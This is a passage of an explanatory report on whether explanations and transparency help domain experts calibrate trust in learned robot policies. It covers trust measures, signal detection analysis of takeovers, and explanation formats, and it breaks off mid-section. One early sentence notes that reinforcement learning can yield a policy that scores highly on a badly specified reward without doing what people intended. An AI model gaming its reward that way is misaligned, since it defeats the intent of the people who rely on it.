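# Do Transparency and Explanation Help Domain Experts Trust Learned Robot Policies to the Right Degree?

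## What does it mean for an expert to trust a learned robot policy to the right degree?

A learned robot policy is a rule, trained from demonstrations or by trial and error, that maps what a robot senses to what it does. Engineers have put such policies into robots that fold laundry, sort car parts and drive on public roads. The people who supervise these robots, or soon will, are mostly experts in the work itself, such as surgeons, drivers and machine operators. They must repeatedly decide whether to step in or let the robot continue. Designers hope to improve these decisions through transparency, which means anything that shows a person a policy's reasoning, confidence, limits or typical behaviour. Experiments can test whether transparency helps, but their results are hard to interpret without a clear idea of what a policy is and what the right degree of trust would look like.

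### What a policy is and where it comes from

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) defines a policy as the set of rules that governs a robot's actions in different situations. A robot vacuum's policy might include backing away from stairs. A state describes the situation, an action is something the robot can do in it, and a reward is a number that scores the result. Formally, the policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action.

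How far an expert should trust a robot depends heavily on the robot's reward. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2015), in *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations*, built a simulated scouting robot that searches buildings ahead of a human teammate. It earns reward when the team has searched every building and when the teammate stays healthy, and it loses reward as time passes. If its designers lowered the weight on the teammate's health, the robot might let that person walk into danger to finish the search sooner. The designers could look up these weights because they wrote the robot's planning model by hand, but a learned policy may not have reward weights that anyone can look up.

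The value of an action, usually written Q(s, a), is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Suppose a robot vacuum is working near a staircase. In this invented example, rewards are not discounted for delay, collecting the dirt earns 10 points, a fall loses 100, and the short route along the top step ends in a fall one time in twenty. The short route is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points. A detour that loses 2 points for the extra time but never ends in a fall is worth 8, so the robot takes the detour. If the penalty for a fall were only 20 points, the short route would be worth 8.5 and the robot would take it. The two routes are worth the same when the penalty is 30, so somebody who watches the robot take the detour can work out that its penalty for a fall is more than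 30 points, but not how much more.

In reinforcement learning, the robot acts, collects rewards and penalties, and an algorithm shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the algorithm learns to predict the demonstrator's action from what the robot sensed at that moment. Some systems combine the two. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes a method for laundry folding and espresso making that trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and experts' interventions. The two approaches tend to fail in different ways. Reinforcement learning can produce a robot that scores highly on a badly specified reward without doing what people intended, while an imitator may fail in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. An imitator can also do the right thing for a bad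 reason. Kadam and Parsa note that policies trained on long histories of observations can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action.

Much current work uses vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers take a network trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output actions, usually a short sequence of movements at a time. This further training typically uses large collections of robot demonstrations, according to *LA4VLA* (2026). Google's RT-2 was the first such model, in July 2023. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* recounts how a robot running RT-2 moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she was not in its robot training data. Most recent models have three to seven billion parameters, by Kadam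 and Parsa's count, and some write out a plan in words before they move. Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026.

Nobody can check a network of this kind by reading its billions of parameters, because no single parameter contains the rule about stairs. Watching the robot for a while helps less than one would hope. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), it is hard to predict from a policy's recorded behaviour how it will behave across varied contexts. For example, the vacuum could make the same detour under many different penalties for falling.

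Testing cannot cover every situation either. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on simulated household-style tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, such as a blurred camera or a delayed command, at three strengths each. Testing one disturbance at a time took 13,200 disturbed trials per model. Testing every pair at every combination of strengths on the same tasks would take 415,800, and a real kitchen can produce more than two disturbances at once. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same difficulty, that a person would need to know what a policy does in every situation to know how far to trust it, but cannot check them all.

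### Who the expert is

A domain expert is skilled at the task the robot performs but need not know any machine learning. Huang and colleagues assume such an expert, and one of their examples shows how that skill helps in judging a policy. The designers of a self-driving car show a driver the situations in which its policy treats stopping as essential: a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and an empty crosswalk. The driver immediately sees that the last is a mistake. A more careful driver also notices that none of the situations involves a pedestrian crossing where there is no crosswalk.

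Neither observation requires knowledge of neural networks. But the driver cannot tell from the pictures whether the car stops for the person or for the painted stripes. A machine-learning engineer might know how to find out, but not know which suture will hold.

Professional background also affects trust before any display appears. The review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) discusses a 1996 experiment in which pilots, who are used to automation, relied on it more than students did. Findings from students or online volunteers may therefore not carry over to professionals, and it is not obvious in advance whether they would overstate or understate professionals' trust.

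### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard account of trust in machines is also Lee and See's, and it predates all the robots above. They reviewed research on autopilots, process control and similar equipment, and on trust between people. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which with a robot means whether the person lets it act, follows its advice, or takes over.

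Social psychology describes a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and circumstances often keep trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or may think well of it but have more confidence in their own skill. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have used takeovers as a measure of trust. This measure is reasonable but imperfect, because takeovers also depend on the operator's workload and self-confidence.

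People can also rely on a robot more than their stated trust suggests. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants rated a visibly faulty home robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but still complied with its requests, including irreversible ones. A questionnaire alone would have missed this dangerous compliance.

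People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See describe real cases of both. They call overreliance misuse. In one case, pilots let an autopilot fly an Airbus A320 into a crash. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in for 24 hours while a broken navigation system took the ship off course and finally aground. In a case of underreliance, or disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

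Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They add two further properties, resolution and specificity, and a supervisor of a learned policy needs both. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Pagliarani and colleagues illustrate a lack of it with a user who trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60% or 90% of the time. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function at the right moment. A user should not assume that a robot that grasps well will also hand things over safely, or that a robot that was reliable this morning is still reliable after someone has moved a lamp. In the demanding sense, calibrated trust matches the robot's reliability in each situation.

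A display has therefore worked if it shows an expert that a policy is bad and the expert refuses to use it, because the aim is not to increase trust.

### Why an average is not enough

A robot's success rate is the easiest thing to tell a supervisor. In a pilot project at Mercedes-Benz, humanoid robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted car parts into trays with a 96% success rate, according to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*. That figure is useful to whoever decides whether to buy the robots, but the worker standing next to one wants to know which trays are in the other 4%. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that a passenger in a car that has driven a million miles without an accident still has no way of knowing which situations the car cannot handle.

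A learned policy's failures are often concentrated in particular tasks or conditions. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that in Google DeepMind's own tests of the earlier Gemini Robotics 2 on a physical humanoid, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The average, 64%, is far from the success rate for either task. Chen and colleagues tested seven models in simulation, two of which succeeded in 95% of trials in undisturbed conditions. Under disturbance, one of them fell to 57.38% and the other to 49.67%. A third model normally succeeded in 92.5% of trials but almost never did when distracting text accompanied the instruction, a disturbance that several of the others withstood fairly well.

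Learned policies can fail after changes that a human observer would hardly notice. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success rates in simulation fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes, with the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position among the most damaging. One policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded in 69.7% of simulated trials overall, 88.6% when the researchers reworded the instruction, and 9.8% when they moved the camera. Moving the camera can also affect physical robots. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot with its camera in positions absent from training succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts with a laptop lid but only 14 of 30 with a headphone stand.

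None of these tests included a human supervisor, so they measured neither trust nor reliance. They do show why supervising a policy is difficult. A surgeon knows which moments of an operation are hard for a surgeon, but the policy can be prone to failure at quite different moments.

### Ten takeovers, two supervisors

In another invented example, a policy handles 90 of 100 situations correctly and gets 10 wrong. Ana and Ben each supervise it through the same 100 situations, and each takes over 10 times.

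| | Person lets the robot act | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right (90 situations) | Justified reliance: Ana 88, Ben 81 | Underreliance: Ana 2, Ben 9 |
| Robot wrong (10 situations) | Overreliance: Ana 2, Ben 9 | Justified takeover: Ana 8, Ben 1 |

Ana and Ben look the same on any overall measure. Both let the robot act 90% of the time, which equals its success rate, and both could truthfully report on a questionnaire that they trust it "about 90%". But Ana steps in when the robot is about to fail, while Ben steps in with little regard to whether it is. He catches one of the ten errors, as many as a supervisor would catch on average by choosing ten situations at random.

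If every takeover ends well, Ana raises the number of good outcomes from 90 to 98, and Ben raises it to 91. But if taking over carries its own risk, as it may in the middle of a suture, Ben could easily leave patients worse off than if no one supervised the robot.

Ben lacks the ability to tell when he should take over from when he should let the robot continue. Measures from signal detection theory can separate this ability from his general readiness to step in. Trusting the robot more or less overall would not help him. If he took over more often but just as indiscriminately, he would catch more errors but also interrupt far more good work. The cells of the table may also differ in importance, as may the errors within a cell. The table counts Ana's two missed errors equally, even though one might be a dropped towel and the other a cut artery.

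### From display to takeover

A designer who wants Ben to trust the robot as Ana does can show him reasons, selected behaviour and limits. Reasons might be a sentence about why the arm moved left, or a heat map of the parts of the image that affected the decision. An account of such reasons, in words, pictures, rules or examples, is an explanation. Selected behaviour might be recordings of what the policy does in critical states, where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. Limits might be the conditions under which the robot tends to fail, or a running estimate of confidence in the current action. Lee and See distinguish information about how automation works from information about how well it performs. Reasons belong mainly to the first kind, limits and confidence to the second, and recorded behaviour gives some evidence of both.

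They also warn that "the mere availability of information will not ensure appropriate trust". For a display to change what happens to the patient or the car, it has to be accurate, and the person has to look at it, understand it, find the robot's next move easier to predict as a result, and act on that prediction.

An explanation can be fluent and plausible but lack faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the process that produced the action. Even a faithful explanation can fail to reveal a fault. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a set of simulated hardware faults, includes a miscalibration that rotates every movement command by 2 to 25 degrees but changes nothing in the camera images until the arm moves. A heat map drawn on those images would look normal before the arm moves.

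People in high-stakes jobs have little attention to spare. A surgeon can't watch the tissue while reading a panel of text. Even when people do read a display, it may be too much to take in. Narayan notes that when earlier researchers showed people a robot's numerical rewards and costs directly, people found them overwhelming and unintuitive for complex policies.

Understanding an explanation of a robot's last decision may not help a supervisor predict its next one, which is the one the supervisor has to decide about. Suppose the vacuum's display reads "detour taken to avoid the stairs". This is accurate and easy to understand, but it doesn't let the owner predict what the robot will do on the next landing, where the detour loses 6 points instead of 2. With a 100-point penalty for a fall, the short route now scores higher, 4.5 against 4, so the robot goes along the edge.

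The expert also has to act on the prediction. A person can predict an error correctly and still reach the controls too late, or defer to the robot, as the people with the faulty home robot did.

If each of the five steps held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why it matters how far along the chain an experiment measures. Ratings of how clear or trustworthy a robot seems record people's opinions. A quiz about the robot's next move tests understanding and prediction. To distinguish Ana from Ben, an experiment must record when people let the robot act and when they took over, and compare those choices with when the robot was right.

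## How can one measure whether trust has become better calibrated?

To find out whether an explanation has made Ben supervise more like Ana, a researcher can ask him how much he trusts the robot, quiz him on what it will do or what it is trying to achieve, measure how far its advice changes his own estimates, or record his takeovers. These measures often disagree, even within one experiment, so a claim that an explanation "improved trust" means little unless it specifies which measure improved.

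Research on explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to explain policies trained by trial and error, has mostly used the easiest measures on this list. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers routinely evaluate explanations without consulting people, and that those who do consult them commonly ask only for opinions. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of 74 papers in the field, only 16 of which included a user study.

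### Asking people how much they trust it

A questionnaire is the most direct way to measure trust as an attitude. But a single rating given at the end covers the whole session, so it can't show whether trust rose and fell at the right moments. It also can't show whether anyone looked at the explanation, so some studies of physicians record gaze as well as ratings.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, collected ratings from 286 online participants and also measured how much they relied on a virtual agent's suggestions. The participants answered multiple-choice questions about everyday scenarios, such as which season suits a hiker with allergies. The agent, pictured as a small humanoid robot, suggested an answer to each question, and 5 of its 14 suggestions in the main part of the study were wrong. Seven groups each saw a different type of explanation,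 such as decision trees, similar past cases or probability scores, and an eighth group saw none. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and when a suggestion was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer. The study had no learned policy, physical robot or domain experts.

The researchers assigned the types of explanation at random, and the type had no significant effect on trust in the agent. The group with no explanation had an average trust score of 63.1, in the middle of a range from 60.5 to 66.2. Participants who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but this may be because some people rate everything generously rather than because explanations build trust.

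Neither the type of explanation nor the explainability rating affected how often participants accepted the agent's suggestions, right or wrong. Even stated agreement predicted behaviour poorly. People who saw decision trees expressed more agreement with the wrong suggestions than people who saw feature importance scores, but did not accept significantly more of them.

This null result does not rule out a modest effect, because the study had about 36 people per group and five wrong suggestions each. The instructions also told participants that a new agent answered each question, which gave them little chance to learn when to trust any particular agent.

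### Asking what it will do, or what it wants

Researchers can quiz people with questions that have right answers. In the simplest version, a person sees a situation and an explanation and picks the robot's next action from a list. Gyevnar and Towers point out several weaknesses. The answer may be easy to guess, and a robot that moves continuously has no natural list of actions to choose from. A task can take thousands of actions, so predicting one may reveal little about the robot's larger plan. The explanation also can't mention the next action without giving away the answer, though that might be what a supervisor would find most useful to know.

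Other quizzes avoid some of these problems. In one, a person says what change to the situation would make the robot act differently, which is close to asking whether the car stops for the pedestrian or for the painted stripes. In another, a person identifies the robot's goal. Researchers know which goal is correct because they train several agents with different rewards.

Towers and colleagues ran such a test with Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They trained agents for four goals:

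- eat dots;
- eat energy pills, and the ghosts that the pills make edible;
- stay alive;
- lose a life as quickly as possible.

One hundred online participants saw moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose among the four goals. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each participant answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method.

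| What the participant saw | Correct goal | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment from its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of the parts of the screen that most affected its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

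The 34.9% for expected rewards is less impressive than it looks. Participants identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% for the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so a participant could recognise it from the minus signs without understanding anything else about the chart. The other goals all produced positive rewards that differed only in size and frequency.

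The sentence about the next action did best on the "stay alive" goal, at 46.5%, but participants also chose that answer for about a third of the questions where it was wrong. With the heat map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for each goal differed from those the neural network used.

Participants were also overconfident. After reading a sentence giving the agent's next action, they felt confident or very confident about 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right. With the video, accuracy generally rose with confidence, but even "very confident" answers were wrong 40% of the time. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to accuracy. They felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although the video led to nearly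 twice as many correct answers. They rated the reward chart lowest, although it led to the second-highest accuracy.

The study used learned policies but no robot or domain experts. It also had no group without an explanation and no attention checks after the opening questions. Its most important limitation is that it measured understanding rather than reliance. Two agents can share the goal of eating dots but differ in skill, and a supervisor has to be able to tell which one is skilful.

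### Measuring how far advice moves people

Being able to predict a model's output does not necessarily help people rely on it better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices using a statistical model. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated them. Those who saw the workings of a simple model with two inputs were the best at predicting its output. They did not follow it any more closely than people who saw only the output of a model with eight inputs, although in the first experiment they reported more confidence in it. In three of the four experiments, seeing the workings made people worse at correcting a gross overestimate for an oddly laid-out apartment. The models were learned from data, but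 they did not control a robot, and the participants were not property experts.

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an operator guesses that a crate weighs 10 kg, the robot estimates 14 kg, and the operator settles on 11 kg. The weight of advice is (11 − 10) / (14 − 10) = 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0, averaging the two estimates gives 0.5, and adopting the advice gives 1. Without the initial estimate, we couldn't tell whether an operator who ended up at 14 kg had moved towards the robot's estimate or had agreed with it from the start.

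The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the operator first estimates 10 kg, the robot advises 10.2, and the operator moves to 11, the ratio is 5. If the robot also estimates 10, the formula divides by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a version that drops cases where the advice and the initial estimate differ by less than five units, then sets any remaining ratio below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take absolute values, so if the advice is 14 kg, an operator who moves away from it, from 10 to 9, gets the same 0.25 as one who moves from 10 to 11.

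Asking people for their own estimate first may change what they do. Participants who saw the model's workings corrected its mistakes better in the third experiment than in the first two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this may be because people who had already made their own estimate were more likely to notice the odd apartment. An operator watching a moving robot rarely has time to make an estimate first.

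Many decisions are also yes-or-no, so there is no distance to measure. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes a version of the procedure for such decisions, in which people choose, see the advice only if it contradicts their choice, and choose again. The researcher can then count how often they switch.

Weight of advice doesn't account for whether the advice was good. An average of 0.6 could come from a person who gives every suggestion a weight of 0.6, or from one who gives good suggestions 0.9 and bad ones 0.3. To learn anything about calibration, researchers have to calculate the average separately for good and bad advice.

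### Counting takeovers

Takeovers are the most direct measure of reliance on a robot. For teams of people and agents, Gyevnar and Towers list task scores, conflicts between teammates and time taken, but not takeovers. A team's score can rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

To interpret a takeover, a researcher needs to know what the robot would have done without it, but the takeover prevents her from seeing this. In a simulator, she can return to the same moment and let the policy continue alone. With a physical robot, she can plant faults in advance.

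Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study people who oversee AI systems. Imagine that every moment of the robot's work gives the supervisor some impression of trouble, and that she takes over when the impression is strong enough. Faulty moments look worse on average than sound ones, but the two overlap. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, her ability to tell them apart is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations, or d′:

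d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

The measure d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) shows how well an expert distinguishes faulty cases from sound ones. H is the share of faulty cases in which she takes over, F is the share of sound cases in which she does, and Z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.2) is −0.84. Ben took over in 10% of faulty cases and 10% of sound ones, so his d′ is 0. Ana took over in 8 of 10 faulty cases and 2 of 90 sound ones, so hers is about 2.85. A second measure, c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)], describes an expert's threshold for taking over and is higher for people who are more reluctant to step in.

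Suppose a supervisor takes over in 50% of faulty cases and 20% of sound ones. Two designers each offer her an explanation, and the table below shows the results. The last two columns assume 100 cases, 10 of them faulty.

| | Takes over when faulty | Takes over when sound | d′ | c | Lets the robot act | Makes the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 77 | 77 |
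| Explanation A | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 88 | 84 |
| Explanation B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 | 74 | 80 |

Explanation A only makes her intervene less. If she had decided, with no explanation, to interrupt no more than 10% of the sound cases, she would have caught about 33% of the faults, slightly more than she catches with A. The fall in d′ from 0.84 to 0.76 is too small to be meaningful, because even with a hundred faulty and a hundred sound cases in each condition, chance would typically shift each d′ by about 0.2.

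Explanation B helps her tell faulty cases from sound ones. With it, she catches 80% of the faults while still interrupting only 20% of the sound cases. At her original d′, catching that many faults would have required interrupting half of the sound cases.

Compared with A, B prevents five more failures but leads to nine more needless takeovers, so B is the better explanation whenever a missed fault is more than 1.8 times as bad as a needless takeover. That is very likely if the fault would cut an artery, but less clear if the robot would only drop a towel. The obvious summary measures still favor A. With A, she lets the robot act 88 times out of 100, close to its 90% success rate, and she makes the right choice more often than with B. This happens because faults are rare. A supervisor who never intervened would make the right choice 90 times out of 100 but catch no faults.

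If a supervisor catches every fault, H is 1 and Z(H) is infinite, so d′ has no finite value. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), in which participants looked for hazards in images, replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. With this correction, a perfect record counts as 95% on ten faults and 99.5% on a hundred, so perfect performance gets a higher d′ in a longer experiment.

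Advice from an AI can shift people's thresholds without significantly changing d′. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 online participants whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with people who worked alone, those who received its recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes, with c lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 if they also received an explanation. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the shift. Because participants were trying to detect the theme rather than mistakes by the AI, the experiment doesn't show how well people catch bad advice.

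In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43, half the supervisor's d′ before she saw any explanation. Four of the datasets also included explanations, which produced no clear pattern in either d′ or readiness to take advice. Some participants were domain experts, including dermatologists, but no task involved a robot. A hit here also means accepting good advice, whereas for a robot supervisor it means stopping a bad action.

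### The smallest experiment that could show calibration

A study needs at least to record takeovers with a good policy and a bad policy, each with and without an explanation. If researchers tested only the bad policy, an explanation that made everyone take over would look like a success, as would one that made everyone leave the robot alone if they tested only the good policy. Without a group that sees no explanation, they couldn't tell whether people would have noticed the bad policy anyway.

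An explanation that improves calibration should increase takeovers of the bad policy more than takeovers of the good one. If the percentages above came from a bad and a good policy, explanation B would raise takeovers by 30 percentage points for the bad policy and leave them unchanged for the good one. Explanation A would lower them by 20 points for the bad policy and 10 for the good one. These point differences make A seem to have substantially worsened the supervisor's judgement, but d′ hardly changes. Researchers should therefore publish the takeover rates in all four combinations along with d′.

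Silva and colleagues' experiment already has this crossed structure, but with right and wrong suggestions instead of policies. A robot version would need to generate the explanations for both policies with the same method, because a designer who writes them by hand can make either policy sound sensible. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest that the "no explanation" group could see a plain description of the agent's next action. If that group did just as well, the benefit would come from knowing what the robot is about to do rather than why.

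Comparing two whole policies tests only what Lee and See call resolution, whether people trust a better robot more. To test specificity, researchers need a policy that they know is sound in some situations and faulty in others. Each participant then sees both kinds of situation, so researchers can calculate a separate d′ for each person. Estimating d′ reliably takes many faults, especially in a study with few experts, because a surgeon who catches five faults out of ten could easily have caught four or six by luck. But the more often the robot fails during the study, the less the surgeon's task resembles supervising a robot that nearly always works.

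## Do explanations of a policy's decisions help people predict what it will do?

A supervisor who can predict what a robot is about to do has time to stop it. Designers hope that explaining a policy's decisions will help her do this. That depends on how much of the policy is preserved when designers simplify it enough to read, and on how well people can use the simplified version.

Most explanations take one of a few forms. A designer can fit a small decision tree to the policy's choices, summarise them in sentences, highlight the parts of a scene that affected a decision, split the expected reward into components, or find a change to the situation that would have led to a different action. Each form leaves out much of what a neural network policy computes.

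### Fitting a decision tree

A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in actions. To fit one to a policy, an engineer runs the robot, records many situations and the action the policy chose in each, and uses an algorithm to search for the questions that best reproduce those choices. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) calls this kind of conversion "wrapping" because the robot first learns with an ordinary neural network and the readable structure comes afterwards.

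The tree is a separate policy that resembles the robot's own, and the robot never uses it to choose actions. A tree with thousands of questions might reproduce nearly every choice, but it would be too large for anyone to read. Engineers therefore keep explanatory trees small, so the trees don't reproduce some of the policy's behaviour. The tree also reflects only the situations in the recording.

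One way to check a decision tree that explains a policy is to count how often the two agree, but a high figure can be misleading. Suppose a hospital delivery cart has 1,000 recorded situations, and in 40 of them a person is about to step into its path. A tree that disagreed with the policy only in those 40 would still match it 96% of the time, but people relying on the tree would wrongly predict what the cart does when someone is about to step in front of it.

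| | Situations | Tree agrees with policy | Tree disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 960 | 940 (98%) | 20 |
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 (25%) | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 50 |

According to the tree, the cart brakes whenever a person is ahead. The policy brakes in the ten dangerous situations where the person is in plain view, but it drives on in the other 30, where a doorway half hides the person. A nurse who had memorized the tree would expect the cart to stop in all 40.

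Standard fitting can easily produce such a tree. Suppose the tree agreed with the policy in 905 ordinary situations and 10 dangerous ones before the engineer allowed one last question. Asking about the width of the corridor would correct 35 ordinary situations and raise overall agreement to 95%. Asking whether something half hides the person would correct all 30 dangerous situations where the tree still disagreed with the policy, but raise agreement only to 94.5%. An algorithm that maximises agreement would therefore add the question about the corridor.

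The engineer could count each dangerous situation ten times, which would make the doorway question worth 300 corrections, compared with 35. But she would need to know beforehand which situations are dangerous and to have recorded enough of them. At a minimum, she can report agreement in dangerous situations separately.

She could also train a tree as the policy from the start. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) describes differentiable decision trees, which a robot can learn by trial and error and engineers can then convert into plain yes-or-no questions. The explanation and the policy are the same if the robot acts on the converted tree, but they can still differ if it keeps acting on the unconverted one.

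### Putting a policy into words

Verbal summaries of robot controllers go back to *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017). Its algorithms describe a controller's behaviour in text and answer a collaborator's questions about it. Hayes and Shah applied them to hand-written rules and to policies trained with reinforcement learning, including policies that use neural networks.

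A program can answer a question such as "When does the cart brake?" by collecting the situations in which the policy brakes and describing each one with terms from a fixed vocabulary, such as "person ahead" or "corridor narrow". It then looks for a combination of terms that covers the braking situations but no others, and puts that combination into a sentence template.

The summary can only express distinctions for which someone supplied a term. Without a term for "half hidden", it leaves out the 30 dangerous situations, just as the tree did. Adding conditions and terms makes the summary more accurate but harder to read.

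*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) compared text generated by Hayes and Shah's method with its own diagrams. Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning read explanations of a learned policy for a simulated taxi. The text listed every condition that applied, and in several trials the students gave up on it. When they finished, they took an average of 97.8 seconds with the text to understand why the taxi had acted as it did, compared with 39.7 seconds with the diagrams. For questions about when the taxi takes a certain action, the times were almost equal.

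All ten students preferred the diagrams. But they decided for themselves when they had understood an explanation, and nobody checked, so the comparison measured effort and opinion rather than whether they could predict what the policy would do. The study involved no physical robot and no domain experts.

### One policy in four formats

People can prefer explanations that are less helpful for predicting what a policy will do. Tambwekar and Gombolay asked 231 online participants to predict the behaviour of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each participant watched four eight-second clips, chose what the car would do next from five options, and rated their confidence. They then answered the same questions again with an explanation of the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short program of if-else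 statements.

After allowing for how well people had done the first time, those with the tree got about 1.1 more of the four questions right than those with the plain text, and about 1.3 more than those with the simplified text. The researchers also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

score = Σ (confidence after × result after) − Σ (confidence before × result before)

A correct prediction counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and confidence ranges from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was extremely confident and wrong about all four clips, and then extremely confident and right about all four, would score 8. Compared with the simplified text, scores were 2.5 points higher with the tree and 1.4 points higher with the program.

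Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. The tree probably had an advantage because a reader can follow a single path of three questions and ignore the rest, whereas a reader of the text must work out which sentences apply. This makes the tree quicker to use for a specific prediction, but not necessarily more pleasant to read. The format had no significant effect on trust.

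The simplified text did better relative to the tree and the program among people with little computer science experience. The tree probably still led in this group, though by less, because it did best overall and only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience. Even so, a format that suits engineers may suit nurses or drivers less well.

Participants' first impression of the car mattered less. Before making predictions, each person watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. The same policy drove the car in both. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the car, but they predicted its behaviour equally well and found the explanations no less useful. A test suggested that the crash also lowered trust, but the data did not meet the test's assumptions.

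The experiment had no learned policy, physical robot or domain experts. A person specified the car's policy as a tree, and all four formats matched it exactly. The results therefore concern how to present an accurate explanation. A tree with the delivery cart's flaw would presumably be just as easy to read, and its readers would confidently expect the cart to brake. No group answered the questions twice without an explanation, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the clips again.

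### Highlighting what affected a decision

A saliency map marks the parts of the robot's input that most affected its decision. One way to make it is to change something in the input, run the network again and see how much the output changes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) did this for an agent in a strategy game by removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy, or changing an object's health by 30%. Another way is to calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one input changed very slightly.

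de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, used gradients to explain a simulated robot that had learned by reinforcement to drive around furniture. The robot's network receives 15 laser distance readings and the position of the goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. For each reading, the researchers calculated how much a small change would affect the forward speed. They removed the plus or minus signs, rescaled the 15 values to run from 0 to 1, and drew a white outline around each object in virtual reality. The thicker the outline, the higher the value.

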